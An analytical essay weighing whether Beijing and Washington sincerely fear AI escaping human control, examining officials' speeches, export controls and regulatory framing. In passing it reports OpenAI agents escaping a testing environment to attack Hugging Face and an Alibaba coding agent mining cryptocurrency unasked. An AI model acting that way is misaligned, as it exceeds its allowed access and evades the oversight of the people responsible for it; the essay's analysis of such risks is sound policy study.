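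In the Asia Society collection on the Shanghai conference, Alvin Graylin accepts that China wants to set standards and create dependence before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. But Graylin also thinks that what WAICO offers, mostly training and access to data and computing power, is close to what the UN wants to provide for developing countries.

Warnings about losing control of AI probably did little to help China recruit these members. Over 1,500 submissions reached the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva earlier in July. Governments cared most about building up their own capacity, whereas safety came first for most of the groups outside government. An official courting Indonesia or Brazil would therefore do better to offer training places and cheap models than to warn about losing control of AI.

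Warnings probably work better on scientists than on Western governments. In late 2025 *Nature* ran an opinion article that praised China's AI regulation and urged other governments to support WAICO. The article prompted Colville to write a reply. Beijing's reputation for taking safety seriously had evidently won it some influential advocates, but it had not won over any large Western government by the time of the signing.

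### Chips and a slower American lead

Chinese companies want advanced chips that American export controls keep from them, and they can use safety to argue for access. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai said that if the United States really prioritized safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories without enough are more likely to cut corners. They most often asked Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists as a sign of goodwill.

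A sceptic would say that Beijing gives up little by offering to cooperate, while Washington would be giving up something real in return. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motive but wrong to refuse a deal because of it. Graylin would instead judge a deal by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. The 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships passed that test, although both navies expected to remain enemies.

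Chinese officials might also talk about danger in order to slow American AI, since a country that is behind gains ground when the leader pauses. If so, they had an excellent opportunity in September 2026, when Elon Musk and Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. The foreign ministry responded with its remark about fearmongering. Amodei's call was hard for Beijing to welcome because the same essay asked Washington for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on smuggling, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But a ministry that wanted above all to slow American laboratories could have welcomed the slowdown and rejected the chip controls. Its failure to do so is fairly good evidence against this version of the sceptics' case.

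### American companies and their rules

In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen gave the best-known American version of this suspicion, comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, the 1920s ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol did harm, and bootleggers welcomed it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In AI, Andreessen argued, the bootleggers are company heads who would earn more if the government approved a few suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people to get rules that suited it.

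A Chinese version of this argument appears in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article. It quotes Li Yong, a senior research fellow at the China Association of International Trade, who says that talk of runaway AI protects the interests of capital and gives companies a face-saving excuse when their huge investments haven't yet produced an overwhelming edge.

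The appeals of September 2026 don't fit Andreessen's account very well. A pause at the frontier restrains the largest companies first and gives smaller ones time to catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to ask for one. The appeals fit Li's account better, because a company struggling to turn spending into an advantage might welcome a respectable reason to spend less. But Li offers no evidence that Amodei or Altman had this motive. Andreessen's comparison to bootleggers and Baptists also depends on some people sincerely believing in the danger, so even a sceptic who accepts it should expect some of the warnings to be sincere.

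### Safety talk as containment

The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the same newspaper that when staying ahead becomes harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Some commentators were suspicious of the official talks even before Amodei's essay. In Asia Times (2026), the columnist Chen Xia predicted that Washington would use the talks to push through global rules that put other countries at a permanent disadvantage, while refusing to compromise on export controls, which Chen considers the issue China truly cares about.

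They have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

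Still, the combination proves less than Chinese commentators think. Someone who feared both runaway AI and Chinese power would want American laboratories to slow down, but would worry that China might then overtake them. Chip controls are the obvious response. A cynic who cared only about beating China could propose them too, so the proposal isn't enough to tell which of the two Amodei is.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a ChinaTalk article, Zhang (2026) writes that Chinese observers underestimate how sincere people like Amodei are. Zhang describes explaining to a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance with a long career around AI that Amodei thinks AI may bring enormous power, that democracies ought to have that power, and that the United States therefore shouldn't sell the best chips to China. The acquaintance could hardly believe that there was nothing more to it. According to Zhang, political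 analysts in Beijing search balance sheets and opinion polls for the real motive and often miss the sincere conviction.

Engineers have reacted more angrily. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post predicting that AI would probably match his own specialist programming within six months or a year. He wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. The post spread widely and won mostly sympathetic comments. Liu is not complacent about AI, but he fears the Americans who control it. Their warnings are unlikely to persuade him, just as Chinese warnings are unlikely to persuade Colville.

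### Motive and belief

Someone can have a motive for saying something and still believe it. People who sell smoke alarms have a commercial reason to talk about fires, and they may well have alarms in their own homes.

In the earlier invented example, a speech about human control raised the estimate of fear from 30% to 36%, because fearful leaders were somewhat more likely to give it. If the sceptics are right, and the rewards are so large that unafraid leaders would give the speech just as often, it carries no information and the estimate returns to 30%. To push the estimate below 30%, a sceptic needs evidence that leaders did something fearful leaders would be unlikely to do, such as neglecting precautions that require almost no sacrifice.

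Colville's argument about open-source models is closer to this kind of evidence than the argument from motive is. So are Colville's tests, which easily got Chinese chatbots to give instructions for making weapons, though these concern misuse rather than loss of control. Chinese safeguards remain weaker than the best American ones, but according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves.

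Warnings to a Chinese audience are harder for the sceptics to explain. Rebecca Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum that Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, and Lu adds that he gave AI safety more attention at a national science conference a few days before the July speech. Warning senior officials does not win customers abroad. Such warnings could still be useful at home, for instance to prepare officials for tighter regulation, and the January remarks concerned future technologies in general. But they count against the idea that Beijing expresses fear only for foreign audiences.

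Paul Triolo, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, came away convinced that Chinese thinking about safety really had changed. A leading safety researcher there joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". A sceptic could reply that a speech meant to impress foreign researchers would sound the same. The growing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that test advanced models and study catastrophic risks is better evidence for Triolo's view, since that work takes money and years of effort. But Graylin heard at the same event that loss of control was still largely absent from the priorities of the companies' own laboratories.

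Trump's remarks don't fit the theory that American leaders talk about AI danger as a diplomatic pose. He could easily have repeated the line about human control to look responsible before Xi's visit. Instead he said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and called the danger a hoax the next day. Those remarks may have served other purposes at home, so they don't prove that he was unworried, but they make it unlikely that he was faking fear to impress foreign governments.

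The administration's concern also appears sincere. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* recalls that the administration had no interest in safety as late as March 2026, then reversed itself in April and held back the release of an American model after Anthropic produced a system called Mythos. If the administration had only been pretending to worry, giving a speech would have been much easier.

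## The case that Beijing and Washington fear different things

A government can sincerely worry about AI without worrying much that AI will escape human control. On the third view, the Chinese Communist Party mainly fears that AI will weaken its control over what people read and think, and that Americans could use AI against China. Washington mainly fears that China will build better AI.

### What "safety" means to Chinese regulators

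In Shanghai in July 2026, people close to China's regulators told Alvin Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. According to Graylin and colleagues, the authorities mostly make sure AI output follows the state's content rules and avoids politically sensitive subjects, and they give much less attention to catastrophic misuse and AI that people can't control. Paul Triolo adds that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), has more often referred to public safety and social stability.

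Local officials have little reason to see it differently. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. An official whose city's chatbot spreads an inflammatory rumour could be marked down on social stability, but no official is marked down because a laboratory skipped a test for deception, at least until something goes wrong.

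The party also worries about what AI learns. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, has said that Chinese data makes up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Chinese developers who train on foreign text use material the party never censored. The Ministry of State Security has warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion.

Chen Yixin runs that ministry, and with it China's intelligence service and secret police. In September 2026 he published one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six risks, none of which was an AI system defying its operators. The first was "hostile forces" using AI to mass-produce political rumours. The others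 were automated hacking, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, decisions by algorithm in "social governance", and military AI.

Chen includes export controls in a list of AI dangers, arguing that countries ahead in AI could invoke national security to cut others off and monopolise technical standards (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". So Beijing also fears falling behind. Puel's French commentary on the essay, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), concludes that the party worries most about its control of the political process.

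An intelligence chief would probably write about spies and hostile forces whatever Xi feared, so the essay is better evidence about the ministry than about the president. In April Chen had already called military AI a key front in great-power rivalry in *Qiushi*, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). The weakness of Graylin's account is that it rests on unnamed contacts. But the two accounts agree, and neither Chen nor Graylin's contacts were trying to please foreign safety researchers.

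### Control as human judgment

When Chinese writers say that people could lose control to AI, they sometimes mean a problem that engineers could not fix. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati points to a *Qiushi* essay from the same week. She writes that, taken at face value, the essay suggests the party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power.

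In *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of people"), Wen Ping, a pen name, asks whether people will give up independent judgment and submit to an algorithm's output, and whether human work will shrink to labelling data (Wen 2026). For Wen, the "deeper danger" comes when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions. Wen draws on Marx's view that machines should extend human abilities and not rule people, and on Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel.

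Suppose a hospital's doctors sign whatever the diagnostic software recommends. The software does exactly what its makers intended, and anyone could switch it off, so this isn't loss of control in the usual sense. In Wen's sense the doctors have lost control, because they have stopped judging. Wen's remedies follow from this. They include new laws, ethics reviews, accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI, but no emergency shutdown and no containment of advanced systems. (Wen's complaint that ordinary people can't question decisions about them would also apply to many decisions that the party makes without AI.)

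A similar idea appears in the overseas edition of the People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, where the academic Zhu Konglin explained Xi's question about how people should get along with machines that think. Zhu said that AI is neither good nor evil in itself, that the risks come from how people and AI interact, and that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. But Zhu also said that thinking machines may develop a logic that people can't fully predict, which is much closer to what worries AI safety researchers. Zhu expressed both ideas in one interview, so a Chinese official who talks about AI dominating people may have both in mind.

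### Washington and the race

American officials are more direct about what they fear. On 20 November 2026, a day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. He called this lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Keeping the lead addresses the threat from a hostile country's AI, but it would do nothing about an American system that ignored its operators, a problem the leading country is likely to face first.

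Trump has rejected tighter AI regulation, saying it could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). "We are leading China, and all others," he posted in September. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) says America has always seen AI as a possible source of strategic advantage, while China more often presents it as a source of economic gain.

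The administration also acts on this fear. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before the meeting with Xi, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. American law already barred the sale of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally train a model on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, sets out the new rule's main parts:

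- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that serves companies from China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power (12 million units of "aggregate TPP"). Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert them.
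- Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file monthly reports.
- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

These conditions depend on who is using the chips, how many and for what, not on how an AI system behaves or whether anybody has tested it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions on "sensitive American technology". Someone who feared runaway AI might still welcome the rule, since it would leave fewer places to build dangerous systems, but the government didn't give that as a reason.

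The timing is weak evidence of how the administration sees the race with China. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The administration was embarrassed and had reason to act quickly. But the fear of losing to China is widespread in Washington. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were drafting tougher measures, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

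Washington's fear of losing to China has limits too. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, that it had ordered few of them, and that its own chips were probably many years behind. A government terrified of losing would be unlikely to sell its rival any advanced chips. But the view that the two governments fear different things only requires Washington's fear of China to outweigh its fear of losing control of AI when the two conflict.

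### Where the fears meet

Both governments have reason to fear that others will use AI against them. Researchers at Tsinghua discussed this with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich in February 2026. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua report that followed, covers misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state groups, and includes a chapter on whether China and the United States can contain the danger.

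In April, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and other Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement in London on AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year groups with little technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The year before, a meeting in the same series in Shanghai had dealt with loss of control. The scientists may have thought that misuse had become more urgent, or that governments would listen more readily to warnings about it. The second reason fits Graylin's view. He expects proposals about loss of control to get nowhere with Chinese regulators, and thinks that proposals about bad actors with cyber, biological or chemical weapons have a better chance.

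Even there, the two governments can agree about criminals and terrorists much more easily than about each other. Chen named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not say that anyone had used them against China. The hacking models that worry Bessent are Chinese.

An agreement between Beijing and Washington to fight misuse of AI would not show that both fear losing control of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, and neither needed to believe that its own missiles might launch themselves. A government fully confident in its engineers would still want to keep AI away from terrorists, so it would sign such an agreement about as readily as one that had doubts.

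The two fears also call for different precautions. To keep AI from terrorists, companies screen their customers, refuse certain requests and perhaps stop publishing their models. Those steps don't help a company keep control of a system it uses only inside its own laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a testing environment, before any customer could misuse them. An agreement about what laboratories do with unreleased systems would be much better evidence of a shared fear of losing control than an agreement to keep AI from terrorists.

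Some measures would help against both misuse and loss of control. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory would need the same hacking skills as a criminal, so a joint test of those skills would help with both. A leader who feared losing control might therefore start with misuse because it is easier to win support for. Cooperation on misuse is consistent with a fear of losing control, but it is weak evidence of that fear.

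### Signs of a shift since January

The Chinese half of this view has become harder to defend since the start of 2026. Xi mentioned loss of control in January and again in July. On 13 September, the Cyberspace Administration published Chen's essay, which lists AI dangers but leaves out loss of control. The next day it released a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework isn't law, as Martin notes, whereas Chinese AI services must pass security reviews before they launch.

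That month a Chinese internet regulator also warned of "extreme loss of control" after the OpenAI agents escaped. Xue Lan told state media that models shouldn't be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement. *Deep mutual distrust* reports both remarks and mentions scares inside China. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked to, a small loss of control. In March 2026 the government banned state workers from using a popular agent, but its stated worry was leaked data, which fits the older idea of safety.

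Triolo called Xi's reference to safety in July "groundbreaking". This is compatible with Graylin's report, which described habits that regulators and companies had formed over years of content rules before Xi spoke. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote for the same collection, thinks that Xi's distinction between risks inside and outside AI systems overlaps with Western worries about control and misalignment. *Qiushi* published Wen's essay on human judgment in July, then warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A binding rule or spending would be needed to show that regulators' views had changed as much as the journal's.

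The American half of this case has held up better. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. But Trump dismissed the most extreme of those risks just before the summit. The administration did have a change of heart over Anthropic's Mythos in April, but the model alarmed people largely because it could hack, which is a reason to fear whoever gets hold of it.

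### Holding both fears at once

The 2025 framework in which Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control also reflected the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In China, work on one concern may even help with the other. A chatbot that answers a forbidden question despite its training is doing something its makers did not intend, so preventing this is a small version of the alignment problem. Rules written for censorship, such as compulsory registration and testing before release, also give regulators a way to check for other unintended behavior.

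The fear of losing a race is harder to reconcile with the fear of losing control. Easy precautions don't create a conflict. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down. But when precautions would take months, American leaders have to choose between speed and safety. Chinese leaders face the same choice, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes how Beijing warned about AI and refused to slow down in the same few days.

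Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader thinks racing carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, while slowing down carries a 30% chance that the rival wins a lasting advantage. If each choice removed the other danger, the leader would slow down only if a catastrophe seemed more than 15 times as bad as losing. If the rival would race anyway, slowing down might only cut the 2% to 1%, and a catastrophe would have to seem more than 30 times as bad. Fear of losing therefore gives even a leader who fears catastrophe a reason to race. Chen (2026) argues in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that winning would not make the shared risks disappear, a point that applies to Beijing as much as to Washington.

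Frightened leaders may also race to build AI, so it helps to look at whether they take precautions that require little sacrifice, and which dangers they name when they have no foreign audience. The table gives each view in its pure form, but the truth could be a mixture that differs between the two governments.

| Evidence | Both fear losing control of AI | The talk serves other purposes | They fear different things | Where the predictions part |
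|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words | Specific warnings about AI that evades people, to domestic audiences too | Warnings mostly for foreigners, dropped when they become awkward | Beijing stresses rumours, spies and stability; Washington stresses China | What leaders tell their own officials |
| Agreements | Checks on the laboratories' strongest systems, including unreleased ones | Broad principles that nobody can check | Practical work against terrorists and criminals | Whether any agreement covers AI that outsiders can't use |
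| Policy | Compulsory tests for loss of control, and delays that hurt a country's own companies | Guidance without penalties | Strict content rules in China, chip controls in the United States | What the compulsory tests look for |
| Companies | Officials press laboratories to contain and monitor their own AI | Published pledges with little spending behind them | Work on censorship in China, and on theft and misuse in the United States | Where staff and computing power go |
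| Surveys | Elites in both countries rank loss of control high, even anonymously | Anonymous answers calmer than public statements | Real worry in both countries, but about different dangers | The gap between private and public answers, and the ranking of dangers |

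## What Chinese leaders have said about loss of control

Chinese leaders treated AI as a security matter well before any of them spoke of losing control of it. At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi asked for technology that was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and officials have repeated the phrase since. Chinese leaders began using stronger language in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used most of it first with foreign audiences.

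### Security governance and human control, 2023

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission, which coordinates policy on issues ranging from espionage to epidemics. Xinhua's summary of the meeting mentions AI in half a sentence, after a call to protect political security. The commission wanted better "security governance" of online data and artificial intelligence (网络数据人工智能安全治理). Some foreign newspapers reported a Chinese warning about the risks of AI, but the summary doesn't name any. The commission also approved a plan to monitor national security risks and give early warning of them (风险监测预警), and Xi later used nearly the same words about AI.

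Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, went much further at the Security Council on 18 July. He said the world had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" (脱缰的野马). He wanted governments to make sure that no risk beyond human control arose and that people could halt AI at critical moments. The power to halt a system matters most when it is doing something its operators don't want, so Zhang was talking about loss of control in roughly the sense engineers use. Ambassadors speak on instructions, so somebody in Beijing had approved the message, though perhaps not Xi himself.

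Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October and called for keeping AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). People who quote the phrase usually leave out the surrounding passage, which calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data and keep AI under human control, so that others can audit it and trace what it did. In this context, the phrase is partly an engineering requirement. Much of the rest of the initiative concerns national sovereignty, false information and opposition to exclusive technology blocs.

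### Red lines, regulators and brakes, 2024 and 2025

At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang gave the plainest warning by any top Chinese leader about losing control of AI. He called AI a double-edged sword, said its development needed a red line that nobody may cross, and said that people must control machines instead of letting machines control them. He was clearly not talking about censorship, but he committed China to nothing and did not say where the red line was.

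The party's Central Committee adopted a long decision at its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that by tradition sets the direction of economic reform. The decision includes AI among the strategic industries that the state should support, and mentions generative AI in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion. In a passage on public safety, the committee orders officials to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The surrounding sentences deal with industrial accidents, food and medicine, biological hazards and cybersecurity.

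That placement was new. The committee put AI safety among things that can injure or kill people, and dealt with what chatbots say in a different chapter. The decision does not explain what the supervision should prevent, but a party study guide went into more detail. According to The Economist, it told officials to abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrificed safety and to keep AI controllable at all times.

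These passages are easy to overinterpret. Later that year, Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University whose job was to systematise Xi's thinking, published a survey of Xi's remarks on AI. Yang (2024) grouped the remarks under strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihood, with no heading for loss of control.

At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo's standing committee, warned that disorderly competition (无序竞争) between countries would bring on a "grey rhino" (灰犀牛), the party's term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He also said that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't press the accelerator with confidence. It was new for a Chinese leader to blame the danger on the race itself. Doing so suits the Chinese government, which wants the United States to lift chip controls,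 and the remark about brakes implies that the driver wants to go faster. Still, Ding would have had little reason to use either image if he thought AI was harmless.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to the state media summary, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also risks never encountered before (前所未遇风险挑战). He called for a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), which was the session's main addition to the party's vocabulary on AI. The summary's official title instead emphasizes self-reliance, applications, and the "healthy and orderly development" (健康有序发展) of AI.

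Lower officials seem to have followed the emphasis of the title. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for staff and students, made the summary compulsory reading. The optional readings included an article by Gao Wen, the lecturer at the 2018 session, about seizing the historic opportunity of AI rather than the dangers Gao has also described.

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He said that however the technology changed, people should use it and control it, and that the world needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. He also proposed the organisation that became WAICO. *China calls for global AI cooperation*, a news report on the speech, includes the words "potential loss of technological control", but as the reporters' background on AI, not as a quotation from Li. The conference's action plan,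 which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, opens by calling AI an international public good and addresses safety late in its list of thirteen points. Li had spoken in more alarming terms at Davos eighteen months earlier.

### What Xi told the Politburo in January 2026

The Chinese text shows that Xi's warning to the Politburo on 30 January 2026 was about new technology in general, although some accounts describe it as a warning about losing control of AI.

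The Politburo's 24th collective study session was about "future industries". Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave the lecture. Xinhua published a summary the next day, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. In it, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) and doesn't mention loss of control.

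*Qiushi* published the speech itself on 1 June. The bilingual version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), repeats word for word the April 2025 language on a monitoring, warning and response system, and adds what the system is for. Xi says officials should prepare for new kinds of risk such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics (伦理失范) and the abuse of data (数据滥用).

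The Chinese text does not contain the usual term for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). Xi names the fields China will concentrate on: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines that run on AI) and 6G mobile networks. Only one of these is a form of AI. A microbe that escaped from a factory would count as technology out of control as much as a robot that stopped following commands. Rebecca Arcesati was therefore right to describe January's warning as about future technologies as a whole.

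*Qiushi* prints edited versions of Xi's speeches, and it published this one four months after the session. Xi may have spoken of technology out of control in January, and Xinhua may have left the remark out of its summary as a detail. Or an editor may have sharpened a vaguer remark in the spring, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos were alarming governments. Outsiders can't tell which happened. If Xinhua did leave the words out, the summaries of other closed sessions, including the one on AI in April 2025, may also omit similar remarks.

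Party members did read the longer version. The party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, made the article the first item at its meeting on 12 June. Most of what it studied was about planning, investment and talent, and only one sentence was about the risks.

### The speech to scientists and the journal essay

On 8 July, Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials at a national science gathering in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full text. The last of his six points was about ethics and safety. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly evident" (日益显现).

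Li Qiang had already used the sword image at Davos, but "increasingly evident" was new. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes Xi's tone as moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The Chinese text supports that reading, though Xi was talking about a group of technologies, with AI listed first. He didn't use the word *shikong* (loss of control). He called for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, better assessment and early warning of risks, and stronger protection for important sites and facilities.

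Xi also told the scientists, under the same heading, to promote Chinese proposals abroad and increase China's influence over international rules. This is useful evidence for the sceptics because it comes from Xi, speaking to a Chinese audience. It shows that he regards safety and diplomatic influence as parts of the same job, but not that safety is a pretext, since a government can want influence over rules it believes in.

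Wen Ping's essay on human judgment in the 16 July issue of *Qiushi* quotes Xi's remark about the sword and gives a semi-official reading of it. Wen denies that the worries are groundless, like those of the man of Qi, who feared in a Chinese fable that the sky would fall. But the essay mainly argues against the belief that algorithms can do everything and should therefore run business, society and government. Wen traces this belief to a Western habit of judging everything by efficiency. The word *shikong* (loss of control) doesn't appear here either, and the essay doesn't mention that an AI system might act against its makers.

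### The keynote of 17 July

The next day Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, which he was attending in person for the first time. Foreign officials and scientists were in the audience, and state media carried the speech nationwide. Yunnan province's foreign affairs office (2026) posted the official Chinese and English texts side by side, and they differ in important ways.

Near the start, Xi asks the world four questions. One of them, in the official English, is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is more like "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" The other three concern security when algorithms help make decisions, governance that can keep up with ethical problems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The question about thinking machines comes closer to treating AI as an independent actor than Chinese leaders usually do, although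 "get along with" (相处) is also how one would describe relations with a neighbour or colleague.

Xi then makes four observations, the second of which is about risk. He says AI should be a "trusted tool" and that countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, create laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which is a complaint about the United States.

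Xiaomeng Lu called the early warning system a notable detail. It was notable in a speech to foreigners, but the Politburo had heard the same list in the same order in April 2025, and again in January. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" was newer for Xi. Arcesati took it as a sign that he may worry about flaws in the design of AI models. That is plausible, but "inherent" doesn't refer specifically to loss of control. The first version of TC260's framework, in 2024, classed unexplainable models, bad data and insecure systems as inherent risks, and listed AI that might one day slip out of human control among the risks of application.

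*Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version, refers to risks that AI "may trigger", but the Chinese has no "may". A few paragraphs later, the English is stronger than the Chinese. It says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese uses a stock formula meaning that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). So foreign readers got a slightly milder account of the danger and a slightly stronger account of China's caution.

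The phrase that made the speech famous among AI researchers comes at the end, outside the four observations. In the English version, Xi says that AI is advancing at a staggering speed and that "we must" do several things, among them "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, he ties those duties to the speed with a construction that means "the more this, the more that" (越是……越要……). The faster AI develops, the more firmly people must hold it to a good direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控).

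Read that way, the sentence is stronger than its translation, because Xi says the danger grows with progress. He would have had less reason to say this if he mainly feared rumours and foreign spies. But the clause about regulation suggests that he also worries about regulating too much. Xi says that officials must precisely judge its *chidu* (尺度), or degree, a word that in party language usually warns against too much as well as too little. The English translation, "precise and effective", omits this warning. In January he had asked officials, in plainer words, to keep future industries both lively and well managed.

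### Escaping control or developing in good order

Some evidence suggests that Xi meant AI systems that escape control. His second observation lists misuse and human control separately, so human control ought to mean more than preventing misuse. Chinese diplomats first used the phrase to describe developers' duty to keep control of their own systems. Zhang Jun had talked at the UN about halting AI, and Li Qiang had talked about machines controlling people. Arcesati thinks that *shikong* in the keynote probably refers to AI systems "running afoul".

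The other reading is that *shikong* means development that has got out of hand. Chinese officials also use the word for prices and crowds, and the subject of the sentence in the keynote is the development of AI technology, which could mean the whole boom. This would fit Xi's other complaints about disorderly growth. In January he complained that local governments blindly followed trends and "burned money" on fashionable projects, and on 8 July he criticised wasteful, copycat competition. In the keynote he compares AI to a horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and says that China wants it to run both fast and steadily. This presents AI as valuable but in need of guidance, whereas three years earlier China's ambassador had warned the UN about a horse that had thrown off its reins.

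This second reading is doubtful because Xi uses other words for a disorderly boom. He puts his complaints about wasted money and copycat projects under planning. He puts technology out of control under risk, next to monitoring, warning and emergency response, and duplicate data centres would not call for an emergency response. So in both speeches the danger is probably that technology does serious harm which the authorities struggle to contain. For AI, that would include a system that defied its operators, a large accident, or an attack that spread too fast to stop. Xi did not single out the first of these in either speech.

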